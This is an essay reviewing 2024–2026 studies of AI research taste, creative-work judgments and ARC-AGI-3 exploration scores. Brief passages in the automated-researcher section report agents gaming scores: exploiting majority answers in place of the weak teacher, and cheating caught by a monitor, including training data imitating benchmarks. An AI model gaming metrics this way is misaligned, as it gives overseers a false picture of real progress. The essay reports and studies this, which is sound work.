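AI systems make ideas much cheaper to carry out. In October 2026, *rTaste* gave six models seven recent NLP papers and asked for five small experiments inspired by each. For each paper, every model worked once alone and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticized and merged proposals. One run failed to start, leaving 83 runs and 415 experiments.

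For each experiment, the agent had to name a statistic and a threshold, and give the probability that the result would pass that threshold. It also ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank. Three models audited the results and judged 194 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. In a later review, the same models rated 73 of those 194 as also going beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of.

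General capability seems to help with this kind of proposing. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model from the same developer, but gave informative evidence about half as often (38 percent versus 74 percent).

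The larger models differed mostly in the kind of experiment they proposed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. The experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, but the reviewing models recommended them for a larger follow-up study more often. It therefore isn't clear which pair of models had better taste.

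Most proposals were fairly conventional. Two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5 percent opened a new direction. For one paper, every run by the four larger models began with the same experiment, a check of a correctness argument in the appendix.

The agents were less good at ranking experiments. An agent's top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent expected from a random pick. But always picking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. The agent's top choice did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 15, so a moderate advantage remains possible.

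Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they wrote them. They also preferred safe predictions. Their first choice passed its threshold 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for their last choice. Choosing this way is doubtful because an experiment teaches little when everybody expects its result.

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than those of a forecaster who always gave the average success rate on the other papers. The agents' Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for that forecaster. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. But new copies of the same models did about as well after reading only the paper and the experiment descriptions, so the agents' own literature searches hadn't noticeably improved their forecasts.

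All these judgments of value come from models, two of which were also among the six that proposed experiments. The auditors saw each experiment's results before rating its value, and they favored experiments that had passed their thresholds. No people did the task, so we can't say whether researchers would rank their own ideas better. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they lost nothing by ranking carelessly.

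There is little need to choose between experiments at this scale, because one agent's five experiments cost about $15 in total to propose and run. Ranking them well would matter much more for a laboratory whose experiments cost a million dollars each.

### Whether taste means matching a community

*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what four research communities published in 2026. It compares both the papers each proposal cites and the ideas it contains. Its main scores don't depend on model auditors or on carrying out the proposals.

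Citation matching uses Jaccard similarity, the number of papers that both documents cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If each cites 30 papers and they share 10, the similarity is 10/50, or 20 percent. The score is based on the closest match for each document, in both directions. For idea matching, a language model summarizes each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model checks which parts agree with those of similar documents, and rarer kinds of agreement count for more.

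The human papers from 2026 matched one another by only 16 to 21 percent on citations and 11 to 14 percent on ideas. The models reached about 26 percent of that human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. Their proposals therefore covered only about 2 percent of the content of the human ideas, compared with about 12 percent for other human papers.

Part of the gap may come from people having newer information. Someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring and talked to colleagues about unfinished work, while the agents could only search older literature. Most of the models were also small or cheap. When two of the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, their scores rose slowly and leveled off far below the human level.

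A proposal could address the same problem as a paper but take a different approach. For example, one paper and one proposal both dealt with the delay when a large model has to load parts of its network from slower memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse recently loaded parts. The proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need next. This counts as a miss on approach, but the comparison doesn't show that the proposal's approach was worse.

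The expert review gives more reason to doubt that matching human ideas measures taste. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of the models' proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but got the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. If matching measured quality, we would expect Llama 4 Scout to have the higher rating of the two, though each model's rating is based on only 16 proposals.

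The proposals that match no human paper are not clearly worse either. Their average overall rating was 38, compared with 39 for those that did match one. The difference was larger for expected success (47 against 54), which is the best evidence that the unmatched ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the models' proposals. Researchers usually abandon ideas that fail, so most failures never become published papers, but nobody had tested the models' proposals and dropped the ones that failed. The reviewers also guessed that 86 percent of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39 percent of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered the proposals' ratings.

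It also matters whose taste we take as the standard. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences. The two models trained on the researchers' ratings predicted their own researcher's choices 77 and 80 percent of the time, and the other researcher's 75 percent of the time. Those trained on language models' ratings predicted the researchers' choices only 46 to 67 percent of the time, but predicted other language models' choices 76 to 91 percent of the time. The two researchers thus seem to have shared a good deal of taste that the language models didn't.

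Gu and colleagues then used these predictions to train a small model to propose ideas for each researcher. The two researchers preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, which is much older than today's best models, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Random choices would produce a result at least that good about 8 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the taste carried over into new proposals.

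Comparing a model's research proposals with a field's later work is a reasonable way to test whether the model can predict where the field is going. To find out whether the field should have taken a different direction, someone would have to carry out the proposals that didn't match later work and see how they do.

### Whole projects with a score

Agents have done best when they could keep trying. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described the Claude agents that recovered 97 percent of a performance gap where two people had recovered 23 percent. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one that often gets the answers wrong. The score was:

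gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, training models, and sharing results and code. They could submit predictions any number of times and got a score back each time. The two people spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers, so the agents had many more hours in total and a freer choice of method.

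People picked the problem and the score, and in the successful version they also started each agent on a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues let the agents choose their own directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. They could develop an idea well but were poor at exploring a wide range of ideas.

People's taste was imperfect too, as the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One agent, for instance, kept only the training examples whose labels agreed with the strong model's internal grouping of similar examples, and recovered 75 percent of the gap. When an hour of an agent's work costs $22, a team can test a direction that seems unpromising instead of debating whether to try it.

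The methods worked less well on other data and models. The best one also helped on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they set it up badly, but they also say the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

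Sometimes the agents raised the score without solving the problem. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a question in the mathematics data was usually correct, so it could score well without using the weak teacher.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used stricter scoring. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would rid small models of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Its score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

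The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behavior. The best method for each closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten behaviors, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods transferred better than those in the April study, perhaps because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once.

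For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviors. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had published on at least one of the ten problems, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The study's team implemented and scored each idea. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

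But the researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents tried 163 methods for deception and were judged on their best result. If human and agent ideas had the same distribution of quality, the best of 163 would still be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They also report that the agents needed about six hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so their lead over the best researchers came from repeated attempts rather than better first guesses.

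In the August study, starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their final results. Assigned directions had helped a lot in the April study, but there they kept nine agents from all working on the same thing, whereas in August a single idea gave a run its starting point. People may have helped in April by making the agents try different directions, which doesn't require knowing which one is best.

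An agent without a score has to judge for itself when it has enough evidence for a conclusion. *rTaste* cites two case studies of open-ended research as evidence that agents judge this poorly (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

### Whether a score explains the successes

Most of these results fit the explanation that agents succeed when somebody gives them a fixed score to raise. But the studies with a fixed score also differed from the others in several other ways, and comparing them helps to separate these factors.

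| Who proposed the work | Was there a fixed score? | Did they see it after each attempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Recovered 97 percent of the gap |
| Agents in Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Beat the researchers' ideas |
| Researchers in Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Lost to the agents |
| The agent in Si and colleagues | No | No | Lost its early lead after execution |

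The researchers in the August study knew which benchmarks would decide the outcome, but they still did badly compared with agents that could see their scores and try again. This suggests that a fixed score helps mainly by allowing many rounds of correction. Written criticism from an expert after every attempt might provide some of the same benefit.

Frequent scoring doesn't fully explain how well the agents did. In April, the agents that chose their own directions did worse than the others, though both had the same scoring. In August, the same system closed nearly all of the gap for reward hacking but only a quarter of it for sycophancy, so some problems stay hard however many times an agent tries.

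Taste is also less necessary when attempts are quick. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 hours of training, which several machines can share. A researcher whose experiments take six weeks would need 17 years to run 150 of them. She can't try everything, so she has to choose well, and these successes are weak evidence that an agent in her position would do so.

Even when agents can try many ideas quickly, designing the measure used to score them still takes taste. Wen and colleagues expect the hard part of such research to become finding measures that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the measures. In August, a monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to build training data that imitated the benchmarks. Models can also try to design the measures, but Muse Spark 1.1 did this poorly without human input.

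Two further experiments would help settle how much of the agents' success comes from judgment. One would give experienced researchers as many scored attempts as the agents had, with an AI system doing the programming for both. If the researchers reached the same results in far fewer attempts, they would still have better taste, even if the agents were cheaper. The other, which *rTaste* suggests, would give agents and people the same fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and let them change their plans after seeing the first results.

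## Experiments on taste in writing, art and design

People can judge a poem as soon as it is finished, but they can't tell how good a research proposal was until someone carries it out. Testers can ask people which of two poems they prefer without revealing who made them. This measures how well a model makes things, but not how well it tells good work from bad, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. For example, the model that Motwani and colleagues trained on short fiction was better at recognizing good stories than at writing them. A model could also pick up the habits of good prose from its training data and still be unable to say which of its drafts is best.

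### Poems and stories

An early study that got a lot of attention, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. Porter and Machery had it write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first ones it produced. When 1,634 people tried to tell these from the poets' own poems, they were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

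Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on seven-point scales. They scored the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. The AI poems were clearly ahead on all 14 qualities except originality.

Most of these readers had little experience of poetry. In the guessing experiment, nine in ten read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the human poems' difficulty for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the readers in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024).

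A later experiment included expert readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which passages were AI-written, the same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages and chose the better-written one and the one closer to the author's style.

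At first the models had only instructions and some examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favored the AI passages:

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Estimated share choosing fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
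| MFA readers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 74 percent of the time, its odds of winning are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 8.

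Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, and the result depended little on how much an author had written. But the fine-tuned model had learned from work that critics already admired, so it didn't have to find a voice of its own, and 450 words are too few to show whether it could sustain a plot. The experiment shows that a model can reproduce an accomplished author's taste over about a page.

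A study published in August 2026 used complete stories, but again tested an old model. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg took three stories from literary journals and three by ChatGPT 4.0 on similar themes. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, more than 1,600 people each read one story, and readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. In two further experiments, 905 people tried to tell which of two stories a human had written. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα* (in Greek), about 40 percent were right in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Familiarity with literature hardly helped, but experience with AI systems helped a little.

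Six stories are too few to support the headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). With so many readers, we can be fairly sure how these six compare, but three other journal stories might have beaten the same AI stories. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice of works. Its two AI paintings and two human ones had almost equal average ratings, at 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5, but viewers clearly preferred the AI painting in one pair and the human painting in the other.

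There is little evidence on how newer models compare with accomplished writers. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a professional screenwriter compared the human originals of scripts with versions from an AI system that had learned writing skills from novels, and preferred the AI version in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing at random would give the AI version at least 9 wins about 30 percent of the time.

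### Pictures, songs and interfaces

The largest blind test of pictures began as a challenge on a blog in late 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of 11,123 people who tried to tell which of 50 pictures people had made. The set had 24 well-regarded human works and 26 AI images, and the median participant got 60 percent right. The two pictures most often named as a favorite were both AI images. Even among participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI image as their favorite, compared with the 52 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

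People who make AI art submitted the AI images, so human taste had already filtered them. The result is evidence of what people and image generators can do together, and much weaker evidence of which images a generator would select on its own.

Experiments on music have looked more at whether listeners can detect AI songs than at which songs they prefer. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one by a person and one made with the music generator Suno. Listeners were better at picking out the AI song when the two were similar. They commented mostly on the singing and technical details, but a listener can notice an artificial voice and still like the song.

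*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current models on designing apps and websites in Figma, a program that professional designers use. The 84 tasks called for 783 screens in total. Each model got the same brief, colors, images and basic components, but chose its own layout. Professional designers then compared the results in pairs without knowing which models had made them.

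Claude Opus 5.5 won 78 percent of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash won 14 percent. Scores varied more between models for layout than for any other aspect of design. Stronger models generally did better, with exceptions such as Claude Fable 5.1, which won 47 percent, slightly less than Kimi K3, even though its predecessor was Anthropic's top model on many general benchmarks.

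The test included no human designs, so it can't show whether designers would prefer the best model's work to a colleague's. Huang and colleagues based the tasks on published human designs, which they could add to the comparison.

### Why experts and other readers disagree

Experts and general readers seem to look for different things in writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, studied the reasons that the 28 MFA writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. The experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the piece.

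*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found a related difference between experts and the general public. A model scored passages for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. Both groups tended to prefer passages with higher novelty scores, but higher scores for making sense predicted only the public's preferences. This may be because the two groups disagree about when an unusual phrase is a mistake, though the model was also worse at scoring sense than novelty.

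Familiarity probably matters too. A phrase is a cliché only to someone who has seen it many times, so a person who rarely reads fiction may enjoy an image that an editor is tired of. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, MFA readers were less likely to choose a prompted AI passage if detection software could easily identify it as AI, but this made little difference to general readers. The density of clichés explained about 16 percent of the effect among MFA readers. After the AI models were fine-tuned, the share of their passages that the software flagged fell from 97 percent to 3 percent, and the effect nearly disappeared.

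The experts may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have marked a passage down because they suspected a machine had written it. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the reason for suspicion, so it is hard to know which mattered. Researchers could test this by having people write passages full of the same clichés and seeing whether experts penalized those equally.

The expert MFA readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.41 for the pairs with prompted AI and 0.67 for those with fine-tuned AI. For general readers the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. The general readers' preference for AI is therefore an average over people who agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

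This affects what counts as surpassing humans at taste. By the standard of general readers, prompted models from 2024 already wrote better passages than trained writers, but by the standard of experts they were far behind. The experts aren't necessarily right, since the public's judgment is the relevant one if the aim is to please most readers.

### How a label changes a rating

AI work that does well in a blind test may do less well when people know its source. Porter and Machery told some readers that all the poems were human and others that all were AI. Readers who believed the poems were AI rated their overall quality 0.8 points lower. This effect was almost as large as that of the poems' actual source, which favored the AI poems.

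Sears and Weisberg found the same combination in fiction. The Indian Express article *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* quotes them as writing that "people actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse". Chen, Zhu and Zheng list similar results for paintings and music. In some of these experiments, the penalty appeared even though people said they couldn't tell the human works from the AI ones, or had already rated the same image without a label.

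Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that people who named a picture as their favorite judged it human-made 77 percent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 55 percent of the time. This held for both AI and human pictures. As a result, at least a third of every group, including those who most disliked AI art, had an AI-made favorite that they believed was human-made.

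People might enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they might take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. The poetry experiment gives some support to the second explanation. In it, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its source, and the chance of a "human" guess rose by 11.5 percentage points with each extra point in the rating. People may also have wanted their two answers to be consistent.

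The poem or painting is the same under either label, so label effects don't show that AI works are worse. They don't prove that audiences are prejudiced either, because someone who values a poem partly as an act of communication has a reason to care who wrote it (the objection from authorship). But blind ratings are more informative for comparing skill.

### Whether models can judge creative work

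The best recent result on judging comes from interface design. Huang and colleagues asked designers to compare pairs of designs, and had three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) score every design against 22 criteria, such as alignment and the grouping of information. The models' scores were higher for the design the designers preferred in 76.6 percent of those comparisons.

To interpret this, we need to know how often designers agree with each other. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers compared pairs of interface screens, and two designers chose the same screen 62.4 percent of the time. The formula used for TASTE implies that each designer is right about 75 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with an individual designer only that often.

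So the judging models' 76.6 percent agreement with designers looks as good as it could be, but the *FigmaEval* pairs were probably easier to judge because some of the models that made the designs were much better than others. We can estimate how much this helped from the design-making models' Elo ratings, which predict how often each would beat another. If each of these models met every other equally often, a judge who always picked the design from the higher-rated model, without looking at either design, would agree with the designers about 69 percent of the time. Judging the individual designs therefore added perhaps 8 points.

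The models also had help from human taste, because Huang and colleagues drew up the criteria from established design principles and problems professional designers had noticed in AI designs. Two of the three judges were also competitors and might favor their own style. Still, the experiment shows that current models can apply professional criteria to new designs fairly well.

Results for writing are less encouraging, though most are from older models. *WritingPreferenceBench*, described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), contains pairs of texts that differ mainly in subjective quality. The texts in each pair were matched for length and confirmed to be free of grammatical and factual errors. Professional evaluators then scored them for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and the benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three evaluators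 had the same preference.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on these pairs. Reward models, which developers train specifically to predict people's preferences, agreed with the evaluators more often than the language models did. A model's reasoning ability had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.08). As with research ideas, training on examples of good judgment seemed to help more than reasoning ability did.

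Models also tend to share preferences that experts don't have. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and two models judged literature reviews. The models agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every aspect, even those where they agreed poorly with the experts. The experts agreed with each other 86 percent of the time on overall usefulness, so the subjectivity of the task doesn't fully explain the models' errors. The paper suggests that the models rewarded polish and paid too little attention to whether claims rested on the cited literature. Having several models vote won't correct a mistake they all make.

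*Beyond Correctness* gives a reason to doubt that more capable models are better judges of writing, but the models it tested are at least a year old. Huang and colleagues pooled the results from their three judges, so their headline figure doesn't show whether a stronger judge agrees with designers more often.

Newer models notice a lot about style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave models short stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by other models. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the developer for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their explanations mentioned habits such as clichés and invented quotations in Gemini's texts. But a reader can spot a cliché without giving it the weight an expert would, just as the models in TASTE gave little weight to novelty.

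### Winning comparisons with narrow output

Blind comparisons usually consider one or two works at a time, so they can't show whether a model keeps writing the same thing. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real users 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to get a similarity score, which is about 0.1 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

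Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. They found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with the 61 percent that Jiang and colleagues reported for all pairs of answers to the same request, under settings meant to increase variety. Answers are still more alike than their shared topic and format explain, but by less than the comparison with unrelated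 texts suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. The metaphor of time as a river is very old, and people might use it nearly as often as language models do. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They do agree that the models' metaphors were concentrated. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river, but many rarer images also appeared, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery made the answers more varied by several measures and the most common idea less common, but the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

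*StoryScope* (2026) compared human and AI fiction using 10,272 prompts, each with a story by a person and stories by five models. It described every story by 304 narrative features. The five models' stories clustered tightly, apart from the human ones. Software could still distinguish the human stories from the models' with high accuracy after researchers had edited the stories to remove differences in style. We would expect many human authors to vary more than any one model, but the five models came from different developers and could have differed more from each other.

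This is compatible with Opus 5.5 being able to identify which developer's model wrote a text, because models can produce similar plots and still have recognizable habits of phrasing.

There is also some evidence that variety doesn't rise with capability. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models produced less varied writing than humans did, and larger models sometimes produced less varied writing than smaller ones.

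A model can win most one-to-one comparisons with human work and still produce a worse collection. Suppose a magazine wants 20 poems about time. The model submits 16 poems that compare time to a river and 4 that use other images. Twenty human poets submit one poem each, all with different images and none with a river. A reader gives 7 points to a river poem and 6 to any other, but after the first river poem she reads, each further one is worth only 2 points to her.

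When a new reader judges each blind pair, the model's 16 river poems each win 7 to 6 and its other four poems tie 6 to 6, so the model loses no comparisons. But someone reading the whole magazine would give one river poem 7 points, the other 15 river poems 2 points each, and the remaining four poems 6 points each. The model's collection would total 61 points, while the human collection would total 120, with 6 points for each of its 20 poems.

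Each person in Sears and Weisberg's experiment rated only one story, so the experiment couldn't measure whether readers tire of repetition across stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studied a common example of this repetition, the reuse of a few character names, and tested a way to reduce it. Three readers compared 44 pairs of stories and showed no significant preference against the more varied names. The test was too small to rule out a modest preference, and comparing stories in pairs couldn't show the main benefit, which is that someone reading fifty stories wouldn't keep seeing the same names.

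A better test would have judges compare whole sets, for example ten stories by one model with ten by different writers. To be fair, it would also include ten stories by a single writer, because many good writers return to the same themes.

### Taste that changes the standard

Even when experts compare whole collections, their preferences show only which work meets their present standards. A work that breaks with those standards, as the Impressionists' did, may lose a comparison today but win one in twenty years. A blind test couldn't distinguish a model that made such works from one that made strange ones, because both would do badly.

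In the fine-tuning experiment, ChatGPT could write in Han Kang's style after training on her books, but someone first had to develop that style and persuade readers that it was worth reading.

Researchers could test this kind of taste by keeping a large set of works that lost blind comparisons and asking new experts to judge them again every few years, to see whether the models' rejected works gain esteem as often as people's do. They could also look for writers and designers who borrow from a model's work because they admire it. For a faster test of judgment, researchers could train a model only on texts from before a known change in taste, then ask it which of the works that critics rejected at the time would later be admired. The model would need to choose better than critics of that period over many works, because reputations also depend on luck and promotion.

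Models may change standards without having this ability. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after they learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing. Some began to value writing for its process and intention rather than the quality of the result. Writers also wanted creative writing programs to prioritize exceptional and unusual styles.

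## Experiments on initiative

On tests of agency, models have become very good at working out unfamiliar rules and finishing long tasks. It is much less clear how well they judge when to do something nobody has asked for.

### Exploring without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games with no stated rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, explains that the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so outside knowledge helps little. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The official instructions tell a model how to format its reply, but otherwise only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to work out what counts as winning.

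The researcher was in a similar position when her readings fitted none of her hypotheses and she ran side tests to work out what to measure. But the designers of every game choose its winning condition, so the player discovers the goal rather than choosing it.

A model gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human number is roughly the median number of actions among testers who finished that level. If it is 10, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 would score 1 percent. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, when it could score at most 4 percent on the level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The amount of reasoning a model does between actions does not affect its score.

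*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule penalizes unguided exploration. But the human action count also includes exploratory actions, so the model loses points only if it needs more actions than people did.

Every game has been solved by someone, but no single person has solved them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on the first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games, so a model that scores 100 percent is well ahead of a typical person.

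Scores rose very fast in 2026. The table shows results on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. With the Standard harness, every model works under the same conditions and keeps only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, a model can use the memory features its developer built for it.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
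| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score was revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Opus 4.6's original score as 0.25 percent, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Standard scores for the last two models and for Argon come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2, presumably with the adapter.

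### Why Astra got two scores on one day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's September scores. The adapter gave Astra no information about the games. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized the conversation when it got long. With the Standard harness, that reasoning was lost unless Astra had written the important parts in its notes.

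The 99.9 percent score shows that Astra can infer the rules and plan a solution, so most of the 37 points it lost with the Standard harness seem to come from losing track of what it had already worked out. The results at different reasoning settings support this, because a model that can keep its conclusions has less need to work everything out again at each move. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the setting, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 percent, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

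Better memory doesn't fully explain Astra's result. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Astra got nearly 100 percent on the harder semi-private games. The Standard score is also informative, because anyone who works alone for a long time has to decide what to write down.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 a game, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed.

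Other harnesses supply more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. They report a score of about 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ARC Prize has not verified. People devised this method, so they deserve part of the credit for the exploration. Methods like this may also fail on new games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a handmade harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

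François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, similarly accepts general settings that are available to all of a developer's customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

By September, Astra was coming up with some of these methods itself. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. When ARC Prize gave it somewhere to run code, it wrote a solver for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

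### Whether this was a step change

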